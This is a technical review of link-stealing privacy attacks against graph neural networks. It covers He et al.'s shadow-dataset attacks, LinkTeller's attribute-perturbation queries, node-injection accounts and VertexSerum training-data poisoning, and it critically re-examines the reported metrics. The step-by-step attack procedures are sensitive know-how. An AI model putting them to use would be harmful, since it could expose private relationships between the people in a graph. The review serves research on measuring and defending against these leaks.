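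He and colleagues conclude that a shadow dataset from the same domain works better. That holds for the citation graphs, but less reliably for the chemical ones. For ENZYMES, the chemical graph DHFR was the worst shadow dataset, at 0.514, behind all three citation graphs.

A shadow dataset gives the attacker a threshold for deciding which pairs are linked. On COX2, Attack-1 ranked pairs slightly worse than Attack-0 but wrongly linked only about 14% of the unlinked pairs. It also missed almost a third of the links. The threshold does not always carry over to the target dataset. When Attack-5 used COX2 as the shadow for PROTEINS_full, the AUC was 0.981 and almost every pair the classifier labelled as linked was linked, but it found only 6% of the links.

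### Why more knowledge can lower accuracy

Attack-4 adds a shadow dataset to what Attack-3 has, yet it did worse on all eight graphs. Attack-7 likewise never beat Attack-6. He et al. attribute this to lost features, since a classifier trained on both graphs at once can't use the class-by-class numbers, which were the most useful ones.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Attack-7 uses the same features with every shadow dataset, but its AUC on AIDS was 0.925 with COX2 as the shadow and 0.520 with Cora. The features cannot explain that difference, so the classifier must have learned patterns from the shadow pairs that are wrong for the target. An attacker can avoid the problem by ignoring the shadow dataset, so these classifiers' lower scores do not mean that the extra knowledge protects anyone.

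### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

People predicted missing links long before GNNs existed, usually from the structure of the network. An attacker who has half of the links could do the same without querying the model. He and colleagues compared the eight attacks with a classifier that does this using three standard measures for each pair of nodes: how many neighbours they share, what fraction of their combined neighbours they share (the Jaccard index), and the product of their link counts (preferential attachment). Most of the attacks beat the classifier, and on COX2 all eight did, the best by more than 20%.

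The comparison is fair for Attack-3, which uses the same known links as the link predictor, but less fair for attacks that also use attributes, which the link predictor did not have. The link predictor may also be easy to beat on COX2. If the nodes in COX2 are atoms, as the work on contrastive learning describes them, two bonded atoms share a neighbour only in a ring of three, so counting shared neighbours can do very little to predict links.

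The attacks also work on other architectures, though not equally well. Attack-6 scored within about 0.01 of its GCN result against a graph attention network on seven of the eight graphs. Its score fell more against GraphSAGE, from 0.964 to 0.883 on Cora and from 0.970 to 0.923 on Pubmed. This may be because GraphSAGE mixes less of the neighbours' information into each node's own.

The attacker also has to guess the target's architecture when building a shadow model. When the shadow model had three layers and the target had two, Attack-1's score on Citeseer dropped from 0.965 to 0.924. He et al. take this as a sign that the attack remains effective, but 0.924 is lower than the score of Attack-0, which requires no shadow model.

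### Models that accept new nodes

Wu, He and colleagues studied the harder inductive setting, in which the attacker's query never contains the suspected link. An attacker with no knowledge of the graph sends the model each node with only a link to itself.

They split each of six graphs in half, trained a GraphSAGE target model on links from one half and gave the other half to the attacker as a shadow dataset. Cora, Pubmed and DBLP are citation networks. In Photo and Computers, nodes are Amazon products and a link means customers bought the two together. LastFM is the social network from the tests on embeddings. The attack classifier is trained on the shadow half, and its input is the posteriors combined with the same pairwise operations as before. Some versions also use node attributes or the three measures of network shape. The table compares the attack AUCs with those of classifiers that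 never query the model.

| Graph | No model: attributes | No model: network shape | No model: both | Posteriors, no neighbours known | Posteriors and attributes, no neighbours known | Posteriors, direct neighbours known | Posteriors, attributes and shape, direct neighbours known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.859 | 0.876 | 0.849 | 0.908 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.889 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.806 | 0.939 |
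| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.924 |
| Photo | 0.813 | 0.930 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.946 |
| Computers | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.838 | 0.941 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.929 |

An attacker who knows nothing about the graph can still do well. Adding the model's posteriors to the node attributes raised the AUC on every graph, by 0.142 on DBLP and by 0.013 on Pubmed. Knowing each node's direct neighbours helped on most graphs, but also knowing the neighbours' neighbours added only 0.0015 on average. The best attack beat the best classifier that didn't use the model by an average of 0.065.

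Part of that lead may come from a weak baseline. On Cora, Photo and Computers, the classifier without the model did worse with attributes and network shape together than with shape alone, although a well-built classifier should not lose accuracy when it gets more information. Wu, He and colleagues saw the same problem in their own attacks on Photo, where adding attributes to posteriors and shape lowered the score from 0.967 to 0.946. They suspect that the classifier overfits the long lists of attributes.

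As with Attack-0 on Cora, the attack may also be detecting shared topics rather than links. The test cannot distinguish the two because its unlinked pairs are random. A better test would compare links the owner used in training with real links the owner left out.

Wu, He and colleagues sorted the real links into ten groups by attribute similarity, and again by each of the three measures of network shape, then computed an AUC for each group against all the unlinked pairs. The classifiers that relied on attributes did much worse on links with low attribute similarity, and the classifier that relied on network shape did worse on links that scored low on the shape measures. The attacks that used only posteriors had roughly the same AUC across all groups. This suggests that posteriors can expose a friendship between two people with different interests and few friends in common, a link an outsider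 would otherwise struggle to guess.

The paper also counts "surprising" links, which the posterior attack found and a classifier without access to the model missed. These made up a larger share of the least similar pairs than of all linked pairs, and the paper suggests that the GNN memorises such links. That doesn't follow from the count, because the classifier misses most of the least similar pairs by design. The share would be higher there even if the attack found the same proportion of links in every group. The AUCs for each similarity level are better evidence of memorisation.

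Unlike the 2020 attacks, these depended little on the choice of shadow graph. When the features were changed to entropies, cosine similarity, correlation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a Cora target gave AUCs between 0.847 and 0.867 whichever of the six graphs was the shadow. Pubmed was more sensitive. Its AUC fell from 0.814 when the shadow was the other half of Pubmed to between 0.737 and 0.768 when the shadow was any other graph. The difference from the 2020 results may be mainly because none of the six graphs is chemical, since the largest losses in 2020 came from mixing chemical graphs with citation graphs.

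The shadow dataset can also be small. The attack worked nearly as well with a fifth of the shadow nodes as with all of them, but using a tenth lowered the AUC on LastFM from 0.869 to 0.727. Guessing the wrong architecture lowered the AUC by about half a point on the sparse graphs DBLP and Pubmed and by nearly 13 points on Photo, which is much denser.

### Links between people who look different

All the classifiers described so far rely on linked nodes having similar outputs. *LinkThief* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) starts from cases where linked nodes have different outputs. For example, if a model predicts users' gender, a man and a woman who are friends will get quite different posteriors.

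Their attacker has the same knowledge as in Attack-4: 30% of the target graph's links and a shadow graph. The attack adds information about the links around each pair, and does so in three steps:

1. It joins the shadow graph and the known part of the target graph with artificial links, called bridges, so that it can learn from both at once. A training procedure chooses the bridges that make the nodes on the two sides most alike.
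2. For each pair, it cuts out the surrounding piece of the joined graph and marks every node in it with a number based on its distances to the two ends of the pair.
3. A GNN turns that piece into a list of numbers. The attack puts these next to the 12 similarity features of Attack-4 and passes everything to a classifier.

Zhang and colleagues justify the bridges with a calculation on random graphs. They define "privacy theft" as the Wasserstein distance between the nodes' features before and after message passing, which is roughly how far the values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They show that this distance approaches its value for a piece made entirely of target nodes as the shadow nodes' features come to resemble the target nodes', or as the share of target nodes in the piece rises. But the distance measures how much message passing changes the features, not how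 well an attacker can guess a link from them. The experiments support the design more directly, though removing the bridges lowered the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.029 on the citation and airport networks.

On five Twitch networks, Attack-3 scored 0.53 to 0.59 and Attack-4 scored 0.50 to 0.54, barely better than guessing, while *LinkThief* scored 0.86 to 0.91. On five Facebook networks from American colleges, *LinkThief* scored 0.85 to 0.89 and Attack-3 scored 0.57 to 0.62. (The Attack-4 figures for Facebook are identical to those for Twitch, so they must be a mistake.) *LinkThief* gained little or nothing where similarity already worked. On the three citation networks it scored 0.91 to 0.92 and Attack-3 scored 0.89 to 0.91, and on the Brazilian airport network Attack-3 was slightly ahead.

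The improvement on the social networks is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the target model. An established link prediction method labels nodes by their distance to a pair and trains a GNN on the surrounding subgraph. An attacker with 30% of the links could use this method without any posteriors, but the paper does not compare its attack with this baseline. Since posteriors alone achieved almost nothing on Twitch, most of the gain may come from the links the attacker already had.

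The test procedure is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack samples these pieces from "the attacked target graph" during testing, but they do not specify whether that graph contains only the known links. If it contains all the links, the attacker was using links they were supposed to guess.

### A language model as the classifier

In citation networks, node attributes come from text, which earlier attacks reduce to word counts or ignore. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the text to a language model, Vicuna-7B. Each prompt contains the titles and abstracts of two papers, their posteriors from the target GNN, and a question about whether the papers are linked. Without further training, the language model did not give a definite answer, so they fine-tuned it to answer yes or no. Since a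 prompt can be any length, a single model can attack graphs with different numbers of classes. The 2020 attacks had to drop their best features to do this.

They tested two kinds of attacker. One knows some of the links and fine-tunes on them. The number of known links ranges from 2,000 on Cora and Citeseer to 30,000 on Ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers. They call this setting white-box, though the attacker still cannot see inside the GNN. The other attacker knows no links and fine-tunes on whether two papers belong to the same category, relying on homophily, the tendency of linked papers to be similar. The table gives accuracy in percent.

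| Graph | Known links: small network on posteriors | Known links: small network on posteriors and attributes | Known links: language model | No links: correlation distance | No links: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.3 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Citeseer | 90.9 | 85.9 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| Pubmed | 83.0 | 86.7 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 90.9 | 91.2 | 97.5 | 77.8 | 88.3 |

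When the attacker already knew some links, the language model was the most accurate on all four graphs. It gained most on Pubmed, where the posteriors have only three entries and the abstracts contain far more information. A model fine-tuned only on Ogbn-arxiv classified about 90% of Cora pairs correctly, better than the small networks trained on Cora itself.

Without known links, the language model's gain over correlation distance was under one point on Cora and Pubmed, two points on Citeseer and more than ten on Ogbn-arxiv. Correlation distance was the best of the eight distances on two of the four graphs and within a point of the best on the other two. These results, reported by Guan and colleagues, suggest they are wrong to call the older method unstable on the grounds that no single distance works consistently. On Pubmed, a correlation distance that combined posteriors and attributes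 reached 84.9%, compared with 79.4% for the language model.

The experiments did not test the language model on the text alone, so the results do not show how much the GNN's posteriors contributed. Two abstracts on the same narrow problem are good evidence of a citation even without the GNN's outputs. Vicuna's training text may also have included some of the papers, with their reference lists. The attack is serious for text-rich networks, but it is weak evidence about how much a GNN leaks.

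A larger language model was not always more accurate. Vicuna-13B was slightly more accurate than Vicuna-7B when the attacker knew some links, but without known links its accuracy on Ogbn-arxiv was 84.0%, compared with 89.9% for Vicuna-7B. Guan and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned the substitute question too well. *Large Language Models Merging for Enhancing the Link Stealing Attack* (2024) proposes an attack in which several attackers each fine-tune a language model on their own data and then merge the models.

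### Trained attacks since 2025

More recent papers often use trained attacks to test defences, sometimes with simpler classifiers than those of 2024. *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025) tests a model for graphs whose links are marked positive or negative. The attacker sees node embeddings and trains a logistic regression on pairs from an auxiliary graph. *GRID* (2025), a defence paper, still uses the 2020 numbering. It treats Attack-0 and Attack-1 as the representative black-box attacks and Attack-6 as the strongest attack with partial knowledge of the graph.

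The attack in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) targets the structure of the whole training graph rather than individual links, and it needs only posteriors. According to the paper, even a simple adaptation of existing link attacks can expose that structure.

*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) considers a graph whose owner deletes the sensitive links, such as those between people and their medical conditions, and publishes the rest. The attacker infers the deleted links from the remaining ones, sometimes using embeddings. One version of the attack uses every remaining link, while a more selective version uses only those that involve entities already known to have sensitive links.

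In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), the owner publishes an altered graph, and the attacker has to decide whether a particular link was in the original. The strongest of the paper's three attacks does not use whether the link appears in the published graph. It trains a GNN on the neighbourhoods of the two nodes the link would connect, then combines the nodes' representations by sum, absolute difference and product, much as the 2020 classifiers combined posteriors.

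*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* still measures link leakage with simple metrics, the Manhattan and Euclidean distances between posteriors. This could make a model look safer than it is. On Ogbn-arxiv, Guan and colleagues correctly classified 49% of pairs with Euclidean distance, 61% with Manhattan distance and 78% with correlation distance, all using the same outputs.

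## Experiments in which the attacker changes the input

The attacks described so far compare the model's outputs without changing its input, and they do not easily distinguish linked users from users who share a topic. An attacker who can also change the input can test for a connection more directly by altering one user's data, querying the model again and checking whose predictions change. Information in a GNN travels only along links, so if changing one user's data changes another user's prediction, a path of links must connect them.

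### LinkTeller step by step

*LINKTELLER* introduced this test for the case of Alice, who holds the friendships, and Bob, who submits attributes and gets back class scores. Bob knows no links, has no other graph to practise on, and does not know the model's architecture. His attack has five steps:

1. He submits the attributes of all the users and keeps the table of predictions, $P$.
2. He multiplies every attribute of one user $v$ by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small number, leaves everyone else's attributes alone, and queries again. This gives a second table, $P'$.
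3. He computes $I_v = (P'-P)/\Delta$. Row $u$ of this table shows how far each of user $u$'s scores moved, relative to the size of the change. The length of that row, $\|i_{vu}\|_2$, is the influence value of $v$ on $u$.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 for every user he is interested in.
5. He sorts all the pairs by influence value and calls the top $m = \hat{k}\,n(n-1)/2$ of them linked, where $n$ is the number of users and $\hat{k}$ is his belief about the graph's density.

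With 500 users there are 124,750 pairs, and Bob can test them all with 501 queries if he reuses the first answer. If he believes that one pair in 250 is linked, he predicts links for the 499 pairs with the highest influence.

For example, in the chain of friends A–B–C–D, with the same simplified averaging model as before, Bob scales A's attribute and measures the effect on B, C and D.

| Influence of A on | Links between them | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
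|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

After two layers, A and D had a cosine similarity of 0.37, although they are neither friends nor friends of friends. A's influence on D at that depth is exactly 0.

### Why influence is zero beyond k hops

The zeros follow from the way a GCN computes its outputs. Without its final non-linear function, a one-layer GCN returns $P = \hat{A}XW$, where $X$ is the table of attributes, $W$ holds the weights and $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after the usual scaling. Bob's change adds $\Delta x_v$ to row $v$ of $X$ and nothing to any other row. Row $u$ of the difference between his two answers is therefore

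$$(P'-P)_u = \Delta\,\hat{A}_{uv}\,x_v W.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are not linked, $\hat{A}_{uv}$ is 0 and so is the whole row. So in a one-layer model, any non-zero influence between two users proves that they are linked.

After the first layer, only the rows of $v$ and $v$'s friends differ between the two queries. The non-linear function acts on each number separately, so it cannot spread these differences to other users. The second layer spreads them to friends of friends, and each further layer spreads them one more hop (one link). After $k$ layers, every user more than $k$ hops from $v$ has exactly the same prediction in both queries.

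Most GNNs have two layers, so Bob's change also affects the outputs for friends of his friends. In a sparse graph the theorem still rules out most pairs, but it does not guarantee that friends rank above friends of friends. Wu, Long and colleagues argue that friends usually will rank higher, because training tends to favour directly connected nodes. This holds in the chain after two layers, where every pair of friends has an influence of at least 0.22 and every other pair has at most 0.17. In a real graph, the order also depends on the attributes, the weights and how many friends each person has.

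### Tests on Twitch, protein and image graphs

Wu, Long and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on the Spanish Twitch graph, then used the attack to try to infer friendships in the Russian, German, French, British and Portuguese-language graphs, which the model had not seen. They also tested the attack on PPI, a set of protein interaction graphs on which the model predicts what each protein does, and Flickr, in which nodes are images and links join images with common properties.

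They drew 500 nodes at random from each graph and scored every pair among them. Nearly all of these pairs are unlinked, as in a real network. They also drew one sample of only nodes with few links (at most 5 on most of the Twitch graphs, at most 15 on PPI and Flickr) and one of only nodes with many links (at least 10 and at least 30, respectively). The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over three samples, when Bob knows the density.

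| Graph | Nodes with few links | Random nodes | Nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russian | 78.7 / 92.6 | 71.8 / 78.5 | 89.7 / 65.7 |
| Twitch, French | 92.5 / 92.5 | 84.1 / 78.2 | 83.2 / 80.6 |
| PPI | 98.7 / 89.2 | 89.5 / 91.9 | 98.0 / 85.1 |
| Flickr | 51.0 / 53.3 | 33.8 / 32.1 | 18.2 / 18.5 |

Wu, Long and colleagues ran the 2020 method on the same pairs, ranking them by the correlation distance between posteriors. Its precision and recall were both 0.0% on the random Russian sample, and its precision did not exceed 2.3% on any of the four graphs. Ranking by the distance between attributes did slightly better on the Russian graph, at 1.1% precision and 1.2% recall.

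An attacker who names as many pairs as there are links gets equal precision and recall, because the number of false guesses then equals the number of missed links. Precision and recall differ in the table, probably because the experimenters rounded the density to one significant digit. For Russian users with many friends, Bob named only about 73 pairs for every 100 friendships, which raised his precision and lowered his recall.

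A real attacker would have to guess the density. On the random Russian sample, a wrong guess had these effects:

| Bob's belief about density | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the true value | 95.1 | 26.0 |
| half | 87.9 | 48.1 |
| correct | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| double | 43.5 | 95.0 |
| four times | 22.5 | 98.1 |

Every row uses the same ranking with a different cut-off, so Bob can choose between a short list that is nearly all correct and a long list that contains nearly every friendship. The short list is probably more useful for exposing particular relationships, and it does not require an accurate estimate of density.

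The Flickr results are the weakest and least certain. The variation in scores between runs suggests that a sample of images with few links could include only four real ones, so one extra correct guess would change recall by 25 points. Wu, Long and colleagues suggest that their GCN had not learned Flickr's sparse structure well, which would leave less influence to measure.

The attack also did much worse against graph attention networks. On random PPI nodes, precision fell from 89.5% to 12.7% and recall from 91.9% to 12.8%. Wu, Long and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, in which the weight on each neighbour depends on the nodes' attributes, so Bob's change alters the weights as well as the message. But their attention networks also had three layers and the GCNs two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of depth. Depth alone can make the attack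 much less accurate. In a later test with three-layer GCNs, LinkTeller's precision on the Russian graph was only 45.7%, and its recall 50.0%.

### Why comparing posteriors failed here

An attack that had AUCs above 0.9 on citation networks found essentially none of the friendships on Twitch. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and how much each difference matters depends on the graph.

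One difference is that the 2020 tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while these used every pair. Testing on equal numbers can hide how poorly an attack performs. On PPI, comparing posteriors had an AUC of 0.64 on the random sample, clearly better than guessing, but a precision of 0.3%. A modest tendency to rank linked pairs higher is of little use when unlinked pairs vastly outnumber them. A later section explains the arithmetic.

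Density cannot explain the Twitch result, because it does not affect AUC, and the AUC for posteriors was only 0.51 on the random Russian and French samples. The number of classes probably matters more. The Twitch model has two, so correlation distance shows only whether the predicted labels match. Tens of thousands of pairs tie for the smallest distance, and Bob chooses among them at random. Wu, Long and colleagues picked this distance because it had done best in 2020, but none of the 2020 graphs had this problem to the same degree. A distance that uses the size of the probabilities would have made the comparison fairer.

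It might not have done much better, since friendship on Twitch seems to have little to do with a user's label. Even the similarity classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on known links did little better than guessing on the Twitch data.

Wu, Long and colleagues emphasise another difference, which is that their model ran on graphs it had not been trained on. In their appendix, they repeat the comparison on three citation networks in the transductive setting, following the 2020 protocol. The table gives precision in percent, and recall was the same to within 0.1 points.

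| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Distance between posteriors | 86.7 | 90.1 | 78.8 |
| Distance between attributes | 73.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |

The older attacks recover links in this test, while LinkTeller is close to perfect. But the appendix changes the graphs, the number of classes and the mix of pairs along with the setting, so it does not show that the inductive setting is the reason similarity attacks fail. The inductive tests by Wu, He and colleagues suggest that it is not, since a classifier that used only posteriors did much better than guessing in those tests.

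Those tests also show a limit of LinkTeller, which works only if the service looks up the private links when it answers a query. If customers supply the links themselves, as in the design of Wu, He and colleagues, altering one user's attributes reveals only the links the customer sent. LinkTeller also fails if customers can submit an identifier but not attributes.

### Adding an account to the graph

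An attacker who cannot edit anyone's attributes may still be able to create an account and connect it to a target user. *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack* (Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2023) assumes a service that returns predictions for user identifiers and lets customers add new nodes with a "connect" request. The attacker gets the predictions for a set of users, adds a node with chosen attributes, links it to the target, and gets the predictions again. The attacker then adds up the absolute changes in each user's class probabilities and guesses that users whose total exceeds a threshold are the target's friends.

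The new account is one hop from the target and two from the target's friends, so in a two-layer model its attributes reach those friends but no one further away. LinkTeller instead changes the target's own attributes, which also affects the outputs for friends of friends, so it has to distinguish friends from friends of friends.

In a GCN, the separation is not perfect. The new link raises the target's link count, which slightly lowers the weight that the target's friends give to the target, and this small change reaches friends of friends.

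Zari and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the new account's attributes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only if both are high.

| New account's attributes | Twitch, French | Twitch, Russian | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each attribute among users outside the target's class | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Copy of a typical user from another class | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
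| Copy of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Copy of the target with a small number added | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| *LinkTeller, no new account* | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

On Flickr, a new account that nearly copies the target raised the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.89. The links were therefore detectable, which casts doubt on the idea that the model had little influence to measure. The gain probably came from the new account's position. On Twitch, position made little difference, and the improvement came from using attributes that disturb the predictions more.

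Even an account whose attributes were all zero exposed a good share of the links. Such an account adds no attribute information, so the predictions for the target's friends change only because the target's link count has changed.

Several of these strategies require more knowledge than Zari and colleagues allow their attacker, who is assumed to know only the users' identifiers. Copying the target, for example, requires knowing the target's attributes. An account with every attribute set to one requires no extra knowledge and does almost as well as the best strategy, so the attack still works under their assumption.

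The near-perfect scores are still a best case, because Zari and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, which requires knowing which users are connected. They suggest that a real attacker could instead estimate the graph's density and pick the users whose outputs changed most, as LinkTeller does.

The attack is weaker against deeper networks. With three layers on the French graph, precision fell from 99% to 85% and recall from nearly 100% to 82%. Zari and colleagues attribute this to one account having less effect in a larger neighbourhood. Another reason, from the hop argument, is that a third layer carries the new account's attributes to friends of friends.

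The attacker in *Devil in Disguise* (2023) adds two accounts. As *GRID* describes the method, the attacker connects account $a$ to user $u$ and records the prediction for $a$, then connects account $b$ to user $v$ and records the prediction for $a$ again. If $u$ and $v$ are linked, there is a path from $b$ to $a$ through both, and the prediction for $a$ may change. The attacker does not need to see a prediction for $u$ or $v$, so a service that shows customers only the results for their own accounts would not be safe. However, because the path has three links, $b$'s attributes cannot reach $a$ in a model with two layers and fixed weights, and the only possible signal is the change in $v$'s link count.

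Zari and colleagues also mention a 2023 attack by other researchers that injects nodes with all-zero attributes and trains a classifier on the results. Zari and colleagues say it works well on graphs with high homophily but requires the attacker to know part of the graph.

### Tampering with the training data

In all of these attacks, the model is already trained. An attacker who contributes training data can instead influence what the model learns, so that it leaks more later. In *VertexSerum*, Ding, Duan and colleagues (2023) start from the weakness already seen on Cora, that much of a similarity attack's AUC can come from telling classes apart. When they scored only pairs within a single class, the AUC of the 2020 attack fell from 0.907 to 0.874 on Cora and from 0.919 to 0.813 on Photo, a network of Amazon products.

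Their attacker supplies 10% of the training nodes, as one of several organisations training a model together might, and knows the links among them. The attacker trains a shadow GNN on this part of the graph and then changes the attributes of its nodes in the target class, in small steps that increase

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{attraction}} + \beta L_{\text{repulsion}} + \lambda L_{\text{CE}}.$$

$L_{\text{attraction}}$ is minus the sum of squared differences between the posteriors of linked nodes, so increasing it makes those posteriors more similar. $L_{\text{repulsion}}$ is the sum of $(1-\cos)^2$ over unlinked pairs, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of their posteriors, so increasing it makes those posteriors less similar. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the shadow model's classification error. Ding and colleagues include it because training on slightly harder examples makes a model respond less to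 small differences, which should give linked nodes with similar attributes more similar posteriors.

The owner then trains the model on the altered data. The attacker queries the finished model about their own nodes and trains a classifier to recognise links from the distances and entropies used in the 2020 attacks. Ding and colleagues also replaced the usual small neural network with one that uses self-attention, which weighs the features against each other.

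They report that the whole method raises AUC by an average of 9.8% over the 2020 attack. Most of this comes from the new classifier and not from the poisoning. Averaging their same-class results over four graphs and three architectures gives:

| | Old classifier | Self-attention classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Poisoned training data | 0.879 | 0.963 |

With the old classifier, poisoning barely changed the AUC on average and lowered it in four of the 12 settings. With the new classifier, poisoning raised the AUC by 0.023, but in some settings the results varied between runs by more than that. The experiment is better evidence that earlier attacks used weak classifiers than that poisoning is dangerous.

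Poisoning worked even when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture for the shadow model. If the owner trained on contributions one at a time, poison added early was more effective than poison in the last batch. *CGP*, by Tian, Hu and Ye, also studies link inference by malicious users who poison the graph.

In *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use poisoning to detect links, much as LinkTeller uses a change in attributes. Their example is a group of hospitals that train a model together without sharing records. One malicious hospital wants to know whether its patient $u$ has a relationship with another patient $v$. It waits until the shared model has nearly finished training, poisons $u$, lets the next rounds of training spread the effect, and compares the model's output for $v$ before and after. If the output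 changes noticeably, the hospital concludes that $u$ and $v$ are linked.

The hospital can poison $u$ by flipping $u$'s label, which requires control only of its own data. It can also poison $u$ by pushing its model updates in the direction that increases the model's error on $u$, which requires control of its training process. The second method reached 91% precision and 92% recall on Citeseer.

### What a service could notice

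Wu, Long and colleagues point out that a service could watch for LinkTeller's unusual query pattern, in which a customer repeatedly submits the same set of users with one user's attributes slightly altered each time. The altered values may also look wrong. Zari and colleagues note that they are easy to spot in discrete data, such as a record of which words a paper contains, where an attribute should be 0 or 1 and not 1.001. An attacker could try switching a single word between 0 and 1 instead, but none of these experiments tested how much that would reduce the attack's accuracy.

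Wu, Long and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of queries, choosing a limit that weakens the attack without affecting honest customers much. They say neither measure comes with a guarantee, so they concentrate on differential privacy. A limit would do more against someone who wants the whole graph than against someone interested in one person, because comparing one ordinary query with one altered query shows that person's influence on everyone else, which is enough to list their likely friends.

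Node injection also takes only two rounds of predictions per target, and repeated queries about the same users are normal on a platform where people join and make friends every day. The new account is more conspicuous than the queries, since an account with every attribute set to one would stand out on most platforms. Less noticeable accounts, such as a copy of the target, make the attack less accurate. Zari and colleagues compare the attack to sending a friend request, but on most social networks the target has to accept the request before a link forms. Mapping a whole network this way would require a new account, or at least a new accepted request, for every person in it, and Zari and colleagues concede that repeated injection may not be practical.

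Poisoning attacks like *VertexSerum* don't involve unusual queries, because the attacker asks the finished model about unaltered users. The owner would have to detect the poisoning in the training data. Ding and colleagues found that on Cora and Photo, poisoning barely changed two things an owner might check, the model's accuracy and how similar linked nodes are. An owner with an independent copy of the attributes could compare it with the training data, but an owner who relies on contributors for the data usually has no such copy.

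## From average scores to real networks and particular people

Suppose a social network has 10,000 users with 20 friends each. That makes 100,000 links among about 50 million pairs, so roughly one pair in 500 is linked. Suppose an attack finds 90% of the links and wrongly flags 5% of the unlinked pairs. On a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, as He and colleagues used, about 95% of the pairs it flags are real links. On the whole network it finds 90,000 links but also flags about 2.5 million unlinked pairs, so its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real links, is about 3.5%.

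In general, if a share $\rho$ of all pairs is linked,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\cdot\rho}{\text{recall}\cdot\rho + \text{false positive rate}\cdot(1-\rho)}.$$

In this network, an attack's recall must be about 500 times its false positive rate for half of the pairs it flags as linked to be real links. An attack that finds only 40% of the links but wrongly flags 0.1% of the unlinked pairs comes close, with a ratio of 400.

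| Links found | Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | AUC | Precision on a balanced test | Precision on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.925 | 95% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 99.8% | 44% |

The AUCs are for an attack that answers only yes or no for each pair. The attack with the much lower AUC is the more dangerous one. AUC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but on a sparse network only rates below a fraction of a percent are useful to an attacker.

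For one user with 20 friends, the first attack lists 18 of them along with about 500 other people. The second lists 8 of the friends and about 10 other people.

The same correction greatly lowers the precision of the 2020 results. The K-means attack had a precision of 77.7% on Cora. With the same recall and false positive rate over all 3.7 million pairs of papers, it would make about 5,200 correct guesses and a million wrong ones, a precision of 0.5%. Wu, Long and colleagues got similarly poor precision from posteriors when they scored every pair in their Twitch samples.

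Links are even harder to infer accurately in larger networks. In a network of a million users who still have 20 friends each, one pair in 50,000 is linked, and the precision of the second attack falls from 44% to 0.8%.

Low precision on a whole network doesn't mean that a particular person is safe, because an attacker interested in that person can often shorten the list of candidates first. If the attacker has a list of 200 colleagues that includes all 20 of the person's friends, the first attack would flag 18 friends and 9 others, a precision of 67%, and the second would make almost no mistakes. This assumes the error rates stay the same among colleagues, which is optimistic, because colleagues resemble each other more than random users do.

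### When the attacker can afford few mistakes

Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026), in *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*, measured attacks at the strict end of the scale. Their attacker has only the posteriors, as in Attack-0, and they report recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Correlation distance against a two-layer GCN gave these results:

- Citeseer: AUC 0.959, recall 20.7%
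- Cora: AUC 0.926, recall 20.3%
- Pubmed: AUC 0.873, recall 0.0%

On Pubmed, the attack ranks pairs well on average, but it can't identify any group of links with confidence because some unlinked pairs score as high as any linked pair.

Agbaje and Olufowobi describe the Cora result as recovering one link in five with at most one false alarm per 1,000 pairs. That is a serious leak, but less serious than it sounds. Over all of Cora's pairs, a 0.1% false positive rate means about 3,700 false alarms alongside 1,100 correctly identified links, a precision of 23%.

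The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it was measured on only 1,056 pairs from Cora. If half of these were unlinked, as in the 2020 tests, a rate of 0.1% allows no false positives, and the 20.3% is the share of linked pairs that scored above all of the roughly 530 unlinked pairs. A sample that small can't distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, and at 0.5% the precision on the whole graph would be about 6%.

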